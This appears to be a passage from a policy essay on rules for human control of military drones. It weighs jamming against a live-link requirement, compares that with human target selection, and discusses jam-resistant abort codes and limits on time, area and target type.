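Soldiers have a strong objection to strict rules on human control. Suppose 100 drones reach the target area and jamming cuts the link to 70 of them. If the rule requires a working link until impact, only 30 can attack. The enemy can therefore improve its defence just by buying more jammers. An army that secretly breaks the rule can attack with all 100 drones, more than three times as many. Since nobody can inspect the software, each side will suspect the other of cheating.

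This argument is convincing against a rule that demands continuous control, but much weaker against a rule that a person must choose the target. With target lock, most of the 70 could still strike, and the army would give up only the chance to break off the attack in the last few seconds.

A link for calling off an attack can also resist jamming better than a link for steering, because the transmitter can put more energy into each bit. If steering takes 10,000 bits a second and an abort code only ten bits a second, each bit of the code can get 1,000 times as much energy. That would outweigh the 400-fold advantage of a jammer beside the target. At ten bits a second, a 50-bit code takes five seconds to arrive, which is too slow to save a car that has just pulled up but fast enough to recall drones after a ceasefire. The enemy would try hard to steal the code.

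The objection remains strong for moving targets far behind the front, where a ban on autonomous target selection would prevent many strikes. Limits on time, area and type of target would prevent far fewer, and because people set them before launch, they don't give an enemy more reason to jam the drone's link.

States could also require a live link until impact only in a crisis before any fighting, or within drone range of a neutral country. Losing a strike matters little in these situations and a mistaken strike could start a war, so the requirement is reasonable. Two armies already at war will not give up two-thirds of their strikes to comply with it.
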